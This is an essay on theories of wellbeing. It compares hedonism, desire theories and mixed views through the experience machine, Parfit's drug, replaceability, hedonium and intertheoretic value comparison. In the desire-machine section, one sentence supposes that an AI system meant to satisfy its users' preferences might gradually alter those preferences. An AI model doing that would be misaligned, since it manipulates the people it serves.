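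Researchers disagree about why people favour the life they already have. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still appeals to status quo bias, along with risk aversion. Basil Smith suggests instead that people want to keep their existing relationships and may be rational to do so, an explanation Weijers (2018) set out to investigate in *Experience machine experiments*. A desire theorist could go further and argue that if people really want to continue the life they have, then keeping it is good for them on a preference-based account, and there is no bias to correct.

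The surveys undermine the claim that nearly everyone would choose reality however much pleasure they would lose. But they don't support hedonism's implication that reality has no value in itself. The answers fit best with the view that pleasure and reality both count and that enough pleasure can outweigh reality.

### Is the machine a problem for preference-based accounts too?

Desire theorists can easily explain why the experience machine would be bad for most people. Someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants by seeming to write one, and someone who wants friends doesn't get them from a simulation. But on this account the minority who want to plug in would be better off inside, and anyone who thinks life in the machine is bad for everyone who lives it should find this as troubling as what hedonism implies. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions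 the conventional view that the machine refutes hedonism but doesn't threaten desire theories.

The desire theory may favour life in the experience machine even for people who want contact with reality. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, concedes that the machine might satisfy more desires than it frustrates, since many of our desires are for sensations, which the machine can really provide. Whether those outweigh a novelist's frustrated ambition depends on how strong each desire is and how we add them up. Some versions of the theory require only that people *believe* they are getting what they want, such as the one Heathwood arrived at when he argued that hedonism and the desire theory converge. The machine is as serious an objection to these versions as it is to hedonism.

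The experience machine is mainly an objection to views on which only a person's mental states matter to her wellbeing. Hedonism is one of these views, but most preference-based accounts aren't. The thought experiment therefore favours them over hedonism, though less than textbooks have often suggested.

### The desire machine

We can satisfy someone's desires by changing the world to fit them or by changing the desires to fit the world. *The Desire Machine* describes a device that does the second, using minor neurosurgery to make a person want everything that actually happens. She goes back to her ordinary life, and nothing frustrates her any longer. But because she approves of things as they are, she has no reason to change anything and slides into lethargy. An AI system that was supposed to satisfy its users' preferences might have a similar effect by gradually altering those preferences.

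If having satisfied desires is what makes a life go well, she is now extremely well off, yet most people would pity her. The case doesn't favour hedonism, though, because she also enjoys everything that happens to her, so a hedonist has to approve of the operation too.

Desire theorists might object that she didn't want any of this beforehand. But if we judge every change of desire by the desires a person has before it, almost no change is an improvement. By that standard, a child who wants to be an astronaut should try never to lose that ambition, since losing it makes her less likely to go into space. If we judge by the desires she has afterwards, one new set of desires is better than another only if she can satisfy it more easily. Wanting to take up woodworking is then better than wanting to go to Mars, and wanting whatever already happens is best.

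One repair is to allow only changes that make a person's desires more coherent, for instance by removing a desire for something she knows to be impossible. On this view, she shouldn't enter the machine, because the desires it would give her aren't a coherent extension of her old ones. *The Desire Machine* rejects this, partly because an adult's desires aren't a coherent extension of her desires at five either, and nothing is wrong with that change. Coherence also can't explain why life in the machine is *worse* for her. If she had lived there since birth, she would have had more satisfied desires than anyone outside and no earlier desires to abandon.

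The paper itself proposes that desires can fit their objects or fail to, much as fear fits something dangerous. On this view, satisfying a desire adds more to wellbeing the more desirable its object is. Many of the desires from the machine, such as the desire for the injustices that actually occur, don't fit their objects and so add little.

This may not be enough. Suppose someone outside the machine satisfies 50 equally strong desires with an average fit of 0.8, for a total of 40. Inside, she satisfies 1,000 with an average fit of 0.02, for a total of 20, so she should stay out. But if the average inside is 0.05, the total is 50 and she should enter. The average might not be very low, because she would also come to want every good thing that happens, and those desires seem perfectly fitting. The theory could avoid this by counting only desires about her own life, or by subtracting wellbeing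 for unfitting ones. In any case, the theory makes a person's good depend partly on a standard outside her actual desires. The paper accepts this drawback and points out that the standard can still vary, since dog food is a fitting thing for a dog to want but not for its owner.

### Parfit's addictive drug

The desire machine replaces all of someone's desires at once, while Parfit's drug adds one desire every morning, a craving for a dose that is always available and brings no pleasure. Suppose the victim's wish not to be an addict is worth 10,000 and each satisfied craving is worth 1. If we add up the values of individual desires, the satisfied cravings make up for the frustrated wish after 10,000 mornings, or a little over 27 years, and a higher value for the wish would only delay that point.

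Hedonism handles this case better, since it implies that a drug that brings no pleasure does the victim no good. But this advantage depends on the drug bringing no pleasure. If each dose gave a slight pleasure, a hedonist who adds up pleasures without limit would have to accept that a long enough addiction could make up for any finite amount of happiness it displaced. The victim would be in much the same position as the soul that chose the oyster's life over Haydn's. The case is therefore at least as much a problem for theories that add up small goods as for theories that count desires.

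Parfit's fix, which is to count only global preferences, works only if the drug leaves the victim's global preferences unchanged. A stronger drug could make him glad to be an addict, and we would then have to decide whether to count his preferences from before or after the injection. If we count the later ones, we get the odd advice that taking the drug would be bad for him but will turn out to have been good for him once he has taken it.

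Tomasik appeals instead to preferences about one's own preferences. Addicts who crave another dose usually wish they didn't crave it, and he thinks this wish can override the craving or at least compete with it. This explains why most real addictions are bad, but it has the same limit as Parfit's repair, because an addict could also come to approve of his cravings.

### Desires that come true without anyone noticing

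Parfit's well-wisher never hears that the stranger has recovered, yet the preference-based account counts the recovery as a benefit to the well-wisher, which seems too generous. But other unnoticed events seem to matter a great deal. Many parents would rather believe wrongly that their child is dead than believe wrongly that the child is alive and happy. In a smaller example from Tomasik, you are alone in a friend's living room with a diary marked private, and you could read it without anyone finding out. He says that reading it would still violate the friend's preference, and he compares such preferences to invisible strings that we break unseen.

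An experience condition, or awareness requirement, would stop unnoticed events from counting. It might require a person to believe she has what she wants, or to really have it and know that she does. If belief alone is enough, she can have a perfect life in the experience machine. Mariqueo-Russell quotes the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who thinks that a desire theory with an experiential component becomes a theory about experience in which desire plays no part. If she must really have what she wants, the machine is bad for most people again. But if frustrated desires also count only when she notices them, the diary's reader and the unfaithful spouse do no harm as long as nobody finds out.

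Without an experience condition, the desire theorist has to decide which of a person's unnoticed satisfactions count. Tomasik observes that he has a preference not to be held upside down by an elephant's trunk, which is satisfied every day without his thinking about it. If each satisfied preference adds to wellbeing, everyone has an enormous amount of wellbeing they don't know about. Hedonism avoids this counting problem because people have only certain feelings at any moment. But it can't explain why reading the diary would harm the friend, though a hedonist can still call it wrong on other grounds, such as the friend's right to privacy.

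### Desires shrunk by deprivation

People sometimes give up desires they can't satisfy. Philosophers call the preferences they are left with "adaptive preferences". Suppose a family never lets its daughter go to school. At first she badly wants to learn to read, but after years without the chance she stops caring. On a simple preference-based account, the deprivation no longer harms her, or at least harms her much less. It would be strange if her family could make the harm disappear just by keeping her out of school for long enough.

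Hedonists can point to the pleasure she would have had from reading, which doesn't depend on what she wants now. But she is also no longer sad that she can't read. If learning to read wouldn't have made her happier overall, hedonism implies that she has lost nothing that matters in itself. So the case weakens both accounts and gives some support to objective list theories, which can still count her ignorance as a loss.

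Counting only informed desires might help, since she might well want to read if she knew what it was like. But as Griffin's caviar example suggested, she may have little in common with a fully informed version of herself. Mariqueo-Russell discusses the idea that whatever is good for a person must be something she would ordinarily find attractive, at least if she were more rational and better informed. Nearly every theory, including an objective list, can pass this test if we allow unlimited improvement in her reasoning, but with only modest improvements she may still not want to read.

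Dale Dorsey's version starts from what people actually value and adjusts their other attitudes to match. This ties the standard to the person's own values, but deprivation can narrow what someone values as well as what she desires. Some adaptation is also healthy. A middle-aged man who gives up hope of playing professional football and comes to enjoy coaching children hasn't suffered the same kind of harm as the daughter. We can't tell the two cases apart by counting satisfied desires, and we may not be able to by counting pleasures either.

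### Can introspection show that pleasure is good?

Hedonists don't have to argue from cases. Sinhababu (2023), in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, argues from the reliability of the processes that produce our moral beliefs. A process that gives 954 true beliefs out of 1,000 has a reliability of 95.4%, and if that is all we know about one of its beliefs, we should be 95.4% confident in it. His argument then has two main steps:

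1. Introspection reliably tells us what our experiences are like, and it tells us that pleasure is good.
2. No other independent source of moral belief is reliable.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

For the first step, Sinhababu compares pleasure with sound. We notice that pleasure is good when we attend to it, just as we notice volume when we attend to hearing something. Galileo's telescope was accurate about distant objects on Earth, which was a reason to trust it about the moons of Jupiter. Sinhababu thinks the accuracy of introspection about volume is similarly a reason to trust it about value.

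For the second step, Sinhababu appeals to disagreement and evolution. Many societies have thought it right to commit genocide. Whatever process led people to such different conclusions must often produce false beliefs. Evolution also shaped our moral beliefs to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, and it would be a coincidence if those beliefs were true as well. If he is right, we shouldn't trust our reluctance to enter the experience machine, and hedonists don't need to explain it away survey by survey.

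The first step is the weaker one. Introspection may show that pleasure *feels* good, which everyone accepts, without showing that it has value. Volume is part of what a sound is like, but a critic would dispute that value is part of what pleasure is like. Sinhababu answers with a second argument, that goodness and pleasure are the same thing. This argument depends on a controversial claim about when moral feelings are accurate. Hope, for example, is supposed to be accurate when its object contains the same pleasure that hope does. If Heathwood is right that pleasure involves getting what one wants, introspection might be detecting the value of a satisfied desire.

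Sinhababu's conclusion is also about everything with moral value, not just wellbeing. The history of genocide shows that people make terrible mistakes about how to treat others. It is less clear that they are as unreliable about what is good for themselves, where they are more likely to suffer from their mistakes.

Even if the argument works, it supports only part of the case for thinking that pure happiness can outweigh satisfied desires. Introspection might show that pleasure is good whether or not anyone wanted it, but nobody can introspect on a billion people's pleasures at once to find out whether their value adds up without limit.

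### Singer and Tomasik change their minds

Peter Singer was for many years a prominent preference utilitarian. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and de Lazari-Radek defend hedonistic utilitarianism and argue that biases distort our judgements about the experience machine. Tomasik describes a podcast interview in which Singer places himself close to the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Singer now thinks that only consciously experienced events matter, though he understands pleasure and pain broadly. This view avoids the problem of unnoticed satisfactions, but it also means giving up his earlier argument that killing a person painlessly and without warning is wrong because it violates her preference to go on living.

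Tomasik used to think that people who refused the experience machine had misjudged the trade-off, but he now leans towards idealised preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and reflected better. His main reason is the Golden Rule, because he would want others to do what he cares about most, not what would make him happiest. If they aimed only at his happiness, they would remove his concern about suffering and fill him with drugs.

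Tomasik also thinks preferences give a fair way to settle conflicts. Imagine a universe containing only Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy, who cares only about preventing them. If Dorothy's preference is twice as strong, Tomasik would give it twice the weight and stop Chris from building, without first having to decide whether domino towers are worth anything.

These are good reasons for respecting what people want, but they may not be reasons to think that getting it is good for them. We could respect Freud's refusal of painkillers while believing that it made his last days worse. The Golden Rule also fits badly with idealising desires, because people ask others to respect their actual wishes, and these may be overridden by someone who acts on the wishes they would have after better reflection. Tomasik admits that different ways of idealising can give very different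 results.

Tomasik needs idealisation because of cases such as a pig whose one overriding desire is to be tortured. The desire isn't a mistake, and it grows stronger as the agony gets worse. Few people could believe that torture is good for this pig. Tomasik suggests that the parts of its brain that feel the pain object to it, even though the motivational system overrules them, and that we should count those objections as preferences too. This is more plausible, but he acknowledges that it blends the view with hedonism. It could also justify kicking people in the knee against their will, if enough of their neurons would accept the kick in return for a trip to an amusement park.

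### A ranking or divided credence?

Each account handles some cases badly, and fixing one case often creates a problem in another. An experience condition deals with the well-wisher but makes it harder to explain what is wrong with reading the diary. Idealising desires helps with the deprived daughter but risks treating what is good for someone else as good for her. Hedonism needs fewer repairs only because hedonists are willing to reject more of what people believe about these cases.

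In *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, Nelson (2020) would be content to show that hedonism is as plausible as its rivals and then favour it for its simplicity. An unmodified preference-based account also recognises just one kind of good, so simplicity favours hedonism mainly if that account needs repairs, which it probably does. But whether the theories are equally plausible depends on how much weight our reactions to the cases should have, and Nelson doesn't claim to have proved his view beyond reasonable doubt.

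Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that such reactions are as unreliable as Sinhababu thinks. She gives hedonism a credence of 0.8 if they are and 0.2 if they aren't, so her overall credence in it should be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.38. The numbers are only illustrative, but she would need great confidence about method to get a result close to 0 or 1. The cases justify lowering one's credence in the simplest summative desire theory and in the strict claim that nothing except pleasure matters, but they don't justify ranking one whole family of views above the other. Some of the remaining 0.62 should go to views on which pleasure and satisfied desires both count, since those views fit the survey answers at least as well as either account does alone.

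## Can new happiness make up for the frustrated desires of existing people?

Hedonium would benefit beings that don't exist yet, but existing people might have to give up their homes, plans or lives for it. Whether the benefit could outweigh these losses depends on premise 4 of the general argument, that happiness in new beings counts as much as benefits to existing ones. Someone can accept the rest of the argument and reject this premise.

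### A village and a computing centre

Suppose 100 people live in a valley, and someone could build a computing centre there to run 1,000 happy digital minds. The residents would have to leave and abandon most of their plans. The amounts below are in preference units and hedons.

| | Satisfied desires | Frustrated desires | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each villager, if the village stays | 10 | 2 | 6 |
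| Each villager, if the centre replaces it | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Each new mind | 8 | 1 | 5 |

To compare the outcomes, we also need to know whose good counts. *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics* (Singer 2011), describes two answers. On the *total view*, we should produce as much good as possible, even if the best way to do it is to create new beings. On the *prior-existence view*, we should count only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige 1998) describes a further option, which it calls *antifrustrationism*. On this view, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, so only frustrated preferences affect the total.

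| Way of counting | Village stays | Centre built |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, satisfied desires as gains | 100 × (10 − 2) = 800 | 100 × (4 − 8) + 1,000 × (8 − 1) = 6,600 |
| Antifrustrationism | −100 × 2 = −200 | −(100 × 8 + 1,000 × 1) = −1,800 |
| Prior-existence view, satisfied desires as gains | 800 | 100 × (4 − 8) = −400 |
| Total view, hedonism | 100 × 6 = 600 | 100 × 3 + 1,000 × 5 = 5,300 |

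On the total view, hedonists and desire theorists both have to favour the centre. Sixty-one new minds would have been enough for the hedonist, and 172 for the desire theorist. On the prior-existence view, both favour the village, since the villagers' pleasure falls from 600 to 300 if they leave. So in this case, whose good we count matters more than whether we count pleasure or desires.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point in a review of the first edition of Singer's book. Singer was then a preference utilitarian and thought this view protected people from being *replaceable*. People are replaceable if someone could make up for killing them by creating others whose lives would be at least as good. Hart asked why new preferences couldn't outweigh a person's desire to live if other people's existing preferences could. McMahan (2025) concludes in *Are animals – and persons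 – morally "replaceable"?* that Singer's later conversion to hedonism makes no difference to what he can consistently say about replacing people.

### Is it good to create a desire and satisfy it?

Singer replied to Hart that satisfying a desire someone already has is quite different from creating a desire in order to satisfy it. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. We may take a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but only because we already want the pleasure of eating when hungry. Singer therefore compared a new desire to a debit in a ledger, which satisfying the desire merely cancels. Fehige's view is much the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes him as writing, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

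Tomasik explains the disagreement by distinguishing two things a preference utilitarian might value. If they value the existence of satisfied preferences, we could improve the world by giving everyone the extra preference that 2 + 2 = 4, which seems absurd. If they value giving existing beings what they want, the extra preference achieves nothing, because nobody wanted it.

Tomasik also imagines a lifeless universe of stars and desolate planets. He finds it intuitive that nothing matters there, because no one exists to care about anything. This intuition fits antifrustrationism, since an empty universe contains no frustrated desires, but it also fits the total view. A defender of the total view can agree that the empty universe has zero value, because it contains nothing good or bad, and still think that a universe full of happy people would be better.

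Singer's own comparison is harder for antifrustrationists. In his Peopled Universe, several billion people have love, friendship, meaningful work and great art, but they are mortal and can't satisfy all their desires. His Nonsentient Universe never contains sentient life. The ledger has a small debit for the Peopled Universe and none for the other, so on this view, it would have been better if those people had never existed. Similarly, an empty valley would score 0 in the example, which is better than the −200 for a village whose people get most of what they want. Singer thinks the Peopled Universe is obviously better. He allows that a preference utilitarian could call the two universes equally good and attribute our reluctance to agree to an evolved instinct to reproduce, but the ledger strictly implies that the Peopled Universe is worse.

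One advantage of the ledger is that it fits two common moral judgments. Most people think it wrong to have a child who will be miserable for a year or two and then die, but they don't think anyone has a duty to have a child who will be happy. We should expect both judgments if frustrating a desire creates a debit and satisfying one only cancels a debit.

McMahan argues that the ledger seems plausible only because Singer chose thirst as his example. He borrows Bernard Williams's distinction between *conditional* desires, which matter only if we are going to stay alive, and *categorical* desires, which give us a reason to stay alive. The desire for water is usually conditional, while the desire to finish writing a symphony may be categorical. We are born without any categorical desires. If acquiring and satisfying them does us no good, then on a purely preference-based account no life gets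 above neutral, and since everyone has some frustrated desires, no life is worth living. This conclusion is very hard to accept, and a desire theorist could avoid the 2 + 2 = 4 problem without it by denying that trivial desires count for much.

### Should we count only people who will exist anyway?

On the prior-existence view, satisfied desires can be good for the villagers, and the interests of new minds can't outweigh theirs. But the view also gives no weight to the suffering of new beings. Suppose each digital mind would have 1 unit of satisfied desire and 8 of frustrated desire, and the builder pays the villagers enough to leave them slightly better off after moving. The view then favours building the centre, even though that would create 1,000 miserable minds.

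Parfit's example of two women raises another problem. The first is pregnant, and her child will have a significant disability unless she takes a harmless pill. The second isn't pregnant yet. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disability, but if she waits three months, she will have a different child without it. It seems equally wrong for the first woman to refuse the pill and for the second to refuse to wait. Yet the second woman's child has a life worth living and could never have existed without the disability, so her refusal to wait makes nobody worse off. To explain what she did wrong, we seem to need to count the child she could have had.

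Singer thought this brought us closer to accepting replaceability. McMahan disagrees, because the second woman will have one child either way, whereas replacing someone means creating an extra person. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating someone who will live to 60. Both add 60 years of good life, but it's hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do each. We can therefore care which possible people come to exist without agreeing that new people make up for the losses of existing ones.

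To avoid the conclusion that the Peopled Universe is worse than nothing, Singer added a second kind of value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. It might include pleasure, and perhaps love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty. He admitted that it's hard to say what to do when the two kinds conflict. McMahan argues that this creates a dilemma. We can justify having children only if a new person's happiness can outweigh her unavoidable frustrations. But if it can, the happiness of enough new people can also outweigh an existing person's desire to live. If preferences always take priority instead, no amount of happiness can justify creating anyone who will have even one frustrated desire.

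Suppose we keep the ledger, add pleasure as a separate good and stipulate that two hedons are worth one preference unit. Each new mind then adds 2.5 units through its pleasure and subtracts 1 through its frustration, for a net gain of 1.5. The villagers' extra frustration subtracts 600 units, and their lost pleasure subtracts another 150. It takes 501 new minds to outweigh these losses.

We could give existing people's interests extra weight, as McMahan does, but any finite extra weight only raises the number of minds needed to outweigh their losses. If the villagers' losses counted ten times as much in the hedonist's calculation, the number would rise from 61 to 601. In a reply published with Singer's chapter, Leslie Francis makes the related objection that greater satisfactions elsewhere could outweigh a debit unless debits have a kind of absolute weight. McMahan accepts that his own extra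 weight isn't enough. He thinks we can reject the replacement of persons only by accepting constraints against harming and killing people, which are limits on what we may do rather than claims about which outcome is better.

### A pill that replaces a person's attachments

Replacement can also happen within one life. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and his life is already going very well. A pill would make him want only to learn about the world. He would give up all the people and activities he loves and spend most of his time happily reading science. He wouldn't be deceived about anything, and his lifetime happiness and satisfaction of desires would both be higher, even after subtracting the frustration of his old desires.

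Total hedonism and a summative preference account both imply that the pill is good for him even if he doesn't want it. The prior-existence view doesn't avoid this conclusion, because he will exist whether or not he takes the pill. John Rawls objected that such theories treat us as "bare persons", who are ready to give up any attachment or loyalty for greater overall satisfaction.

One reply is that the man is wrong about his own good, like a smoker who gives too little weight to how he will feel at 70. But the smoker will have those feelings at 70 even if he ignores them now. The man will be enthusiastic about reading science all day only if he takes the pill, so if he refuses, he isn't neglecting any desire he will ever have.

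Another reply is that we shouldn't manipulate people without their consent, partly because it destroys trust. The essay accepts these as good practical reasons but notes that they don't count against the claim that the pill would be better *for him*. It would be strange to protect him from something only because it would benefit him in the wrong way. Someone might instead say that his two possible lives are too different to compare. Then we would have no reason to want him to avoid the pill, and Arneson concludes that if a friend swallowed one by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

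The essay favours a *preference-affecting* view, which applies restrictions like the prior-existence view's to desires as well as to people. On this view, satisfying a person's existing desire is good for them, but creating a new satisfied desire isn't good for its own sake. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls a desire theory of this kind *reactive* and contrasts it with a *proactive* theory, on which people benefit from acquiring new satisfied desires. He considers several ways of stating the reactive theory and argues that they all have significant drawbacks.

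A child who comes to love music at ten seems better off for it, even if she had never wanted anything of the kind. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, also argues that it sometimes seems morally right to satisfy people by changing their preferences instead of the facts. McMahan suggests the more moderate restriction that new desires improve a person's life only if she remains highly psychologically continuous with her earlier self. This distinguishes the music lover from the man who takes the pill. It might not exclude a pill that worked slowly over thirty years, but such a pill would be less obviously bad for him.

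A hybrid view would count both existing desires and total satisfaction, so the pill is better for him only if the gain is large enough. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* rejects this view because it still imposes other people's values on him. But the hybrid view may be the most natural position for anyone who finds both sides of the case plausible, and it allows a very large amount of new happiness to outweigh his attachments.

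### Would a universe of hedonium be better?

On total hedonism, turning all of humanity into hedonium would be an improvement as long as the hedonium contained more pleasure than the future it replaced. Singer describes a milder case of the same problem. If it is good to create happy life, and happy people are not preferable to happy animals, then perhaps we should replace nearly all humans with a much larger number of small, happy animals.

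Some objections to the button are about whether the result would be better. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* argues that people who find a vast happy future attractive usually imagine happy *lives*, with friends, plans and memories, and that the most efficient way to produce pleasure might contain none of these. Simulating the moment when someone's partner accepts a marriage proposal, on a loop, might take fewer resources than simulating the relationship that led up to it. Simulating people who know one another also takes more resources than simulating solitary people, because 100 people who all know one another need 9,900 mental representations of each other in total, while 100 solitary people need none. The most efficient option might even be to repeat one excitable butterfly's experience of sipping nectar as many times as possible.

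A hedonist can answer that the butterfly universe may be impossible, because consciousness might require plans or a sense of oneself over time, in which case pleasure could exist only within something like a life. The essay responds that someone who says only GDP matters, but wouldn't want to maximise it if higher GDP no longer meant higher welfare, doesn't actually think only GDP matters. Likewise, anyone who would reject the butterfly universe if it were possible already values something besides pleasure, whichever theory of consciousness is true.

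The hedonist could say that pleasure counts only when it occurs within a life. But she would then have to explain why lives matter if pleasure is the only good, and depending on what she means by a life, she might have to disregard some animals. A self-described hedonistic utilitarian who replied to the essay says instead that the best mental states are probably rich experiences rather than simple pleasures. He expects a mind's happiness to grow faster than its computing power, so his ideal future has large, interconnected minds that keep growing. He may be right, but nobody knows how happiness scales with computation, and the butterfly case concerns what we should think if he is wrong. Hedonists who accept the butterfly universe are at least consistent.

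Switching to the preference-based account wouldn't avoid the problem. Someone could create beings that exist for a moment, have one desire, satisfy it and have no wish to continue. On the total view, enough of these would also be better than a world of ordinary people. Another reply to the essay suggests that the problem comes from treating happiness as what fundamentally matters, when it may matter only because it makes life better for individuals, who matter in themselves. Singer illustrates the opposite view by comparing individuals to receptacles, where it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents go into another.

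Some people who were once willing to press the button have also come to doubt that hedonism is as simple as it looks. If the boundary of consciousness is as blurry as that of life, which has borderline cases such as viruses, then deciding what counts as pleasure requires many judgement calls. Hedonism would then lose much of its advantage in simplicity over views that also value beauty or staying alive. This is a reason not to be very confident that hedonium would be best, though it isn't evidence that hedonium would be worthless.

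### Consent, rights and cooperation

Other objections are about pressing the button, and someone can hold them while believing that hedonium would be better than anything else. To separate these from objections to the value claim, suppose the button affects only a distant galaxy that will always be lifeless and that nobody has plans for. Pressing it would kill no one and override no one's wishes. Someone who still thinks that the galaxy would be no better for being full of hedonium objects to the value claim. If their doubts disappear, they were objecting to what the original button does to people, and they may be happy to divide the universe's resources.

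The most obvious objection to the original button is that it kills everyone without their consent. McMahan's constraints would ordinarily forbid this, but he doesn't think they are absolute, and he allows that replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions. A hedonist could argue that the chance to create a galaxy of bliss is extreme enough. Ruling out the button completely would require either a right that no amount of good can override or a limit on how good hedonium could be.

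Tomasik thinks preference utilitarianism protects autonomy better than hedonism, under which he can imagine someone dragging dissidents "kicking and screaming into the pleasure chambers". It does if we count only the desires people already have, but if new desires count too, the dissidents' new enthusiasm for the chambers could outweigh their resistance, as in the case of the pill. Tomasik also worries that, in practice, overriding people's choices for their own good makes them resentful and invites corruption by authoritarian leaders.

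Cooperation provides a different kind of reason. The hedonist who defended rich experiences says he sees himself as working with everyone else who cares about the long-term future, and wouldn't bring about a future they would reject, even if he were completely certain of his moral view. People with different values can usually all do better by making agreements than by fighting over the outcome, but they can make agreements only if they expect each other to keep them.

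Acting alone is also risky when many people have the same opportunity. Suppose 20 people could each press the button, and pressing it would be a terrible mistake. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that they should press it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It gives even a confident hedonist a reason to wait for others to agree, because the person most willing to press the button has likely overestimated its value the most.

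Some of these reasons don't apply to everyone. A hedonist who needed nothing from anyone else would have little to gain from keeping agreements, and the unilateralist's curse wouldn't arise if she were the only person who could press the button. But the villagers' objection that she never asked them would still be just as strong.

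## Can pleasure and satisfied desire be measured on one scale?

In the valley, it took 501 happy digital minds to outweigh the villagers' losses, but that number depends on the stipulation that one preference unit is worth two hedons. If a preference unit were worth one hedon, 226 minds would be enough. If it were worth ten, no number of minds would be enough, because each new mind's pleasure wouldn't make up for its own frustrated desires. A pluralist can treat the exchange rate as part of her theory. Someone unsure whether hedonism or the preference-based account is right has a harder time, because neither account contains a rate.

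### Why neither theory supplies a rate

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, illustrates the problem with hedonistic utilitarianism and preference utilitarianism, which differ only in what they count. Even if we stipulate that both use an interval scale, we still don't know how much pleasure offsets the dissatisfaction of a preference of a given strength.

Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* illustrates the difficulty with two theories, one on which only happiness is good in itself and one on which only virtue is. Neither theory assigns the other's good any value that could be traded against its own. Averaging the values from the two theories is then like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

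Carr thinks a harder problem arises when one of the theories only ranks the options, as a preference-based account might if it counts only preferences about whole lives. But she doubts that a moral theory that only ranks options is credible. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't imply that the bombing is *much* worse. Preferences about whole lives also seem to vary in strength, even if nobody can put exact numbers on them. So the cook's main difficulty is the lack of an exchange rate between pleasure and satisfied desire.

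### Clara's pleasures

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, begins with an easier case. Clara is certain that we should bring about the best outcomes and that pleasure is good in itself, but she isn't sure whether beauty is too. She divides her credence between a theory on which only pleasure counts and one on which both count. The second theory sets an exchange rate between pleasure and beauty, so Tarsney can define an *aestheton* as the amount of aesthetic value that is worth one hedon on that theory.

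If Clara has a credence of *p* in the pleasure-only theory, an option that produces *h* hedons and *a* aesthetons has an expected value of

*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (*h* + *a*) = *h* + (1 − *p*) × *a*.

Suppose *p* is 0.51 and she can have either 100 hedons and no aesthetons or 99 hedons and 1,000 aesthetons. The first option has an expected value of 100, and the second has an expected value of 99 + 0.49 × 1,000 = 589. She should choose the second, although she thinks it slightly more likely than not that beauty is worth nothing.

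The comparison works because both theories count pleasure, and for the same reasons. Other methods, such as the variance normalisation that MacAskill and colleagues discuss, rescale theories using only the numbers they assign. Tarsney thinks we also need to look at what the theories count and why.

He supports this by comparing it to ordinary uncertainty. Bob is certain that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, but he doesn't know whether pressing a red button will save five people or kill ten. Nobody would think that a hedon is worth more if the button turns out to be safe. Tarsney argues that the value of a hedon likewise shouldn't depend on whether beauty is valuable, unless Clara has some special reason to think it does.

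### A mixed theory as a bridge

Hedonism and a pure preference theory have no good in common, so Clara's method doesn't apply to them directly. But someone unsure which of them is true may also have some credence in a mixed theory that counts both pleasure and satisfied desire as good, and Tarsney suggests comparing the two theories through the mixed one.

Let *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃* be her credences in hedonism, the pure preference theory and the mixed theory, and suppose that a preference unit is worth *r* hedons on the mixed theory. An option produces *H* hedons and *D* preference units. We can then put all three theories on one scale:

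1. Let a hedon be worth 1 on hedonism. The option is then worth *H*.
2. Assume that a hedon is also worth 1 on the mixed theory. A preference unit is then worth *r*, and the option is worth *H* + *rD*.
3. Assume that a preference unit is worth as much on the pure preference theory as on the mixed one. The option is then worth *rD*.

Multiplying each value by her credence in the theory and adding the results gives

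*p₁H* + *p₂rD* + *p₃*(*H* + *rD*) = (*p₁* + *p₃*)*H* + *r*(*p₂* + *p₃*)*D*.

If the credences are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and *r* is 2, this comes to 0.5*H* + 1.4*D*, so one preference unit offsets 1.4/0.5, or 2.8, hedons. That is more than the 2 hedons it is worth on the mixed theory, because she thinks satisfied desires are more likely to count than pleasure is.

The monk's day contains 2 hedons and 5 preference units if he fasts, and 8 hedons and 1 preference unit if he eats the full meal. With these credences, fasting has an expected value of 8 and eating the meal has an expected value of 5.4, so the cook should leave no food at the monk's door.

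The cook needs very little credence in the mixed theory for this to work. If he lowered it to 0.001 and raised his credence in the pure preference theory to 0.699, a preference unit would offset about 4.65 hedons. If he lowered it to 0, he would have no basis for *r*. He can have a view about how pleasure would compare with satisfied desire if both counted, even if he is nearly sure that only one of them does. So he can use a theory he regards as almost certainly false to set the scale for the theories he takes seriously, though this may seem odd.

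Some goods may not be measurable on a common scale. Tarsney's example is someone drawn both to utilitarianism and to Nietzschean perfectionism, the view that people should perfect themselves. If she came to accept the positive claims of both, she might think that general happiness and her own self-perfection can't be weighed against each other at all. Or one good might take absolute priority over the other, as Kantian duties do over other reasons. These worries seem less serious for pleasure and satisfied desire, because survey answers about the experience machine suggest that many people trade pleasure against other things they want.

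If Heathwood is right that pleasure is the believed satisfaction of a present desire, the mixed theory would have to avoid counting the same episodes twice. But a desire theorist who accepted his convergence argument wouldn't need a way to compare pleasure with satisfied desire, since hedonism and the desire theory would be the same theory.

### Is a hedon always worth the same?

The bridge depends on the assumption that a good is worth the same on every theory that counts it, which someone might have reason to reject. Rebecca Stangl suggested to Tarsney that if pleasure matters because it contributes to a good life, discovering that beauty also contributes might make pleasure less important than it seemed when we thought it was the only contributor.

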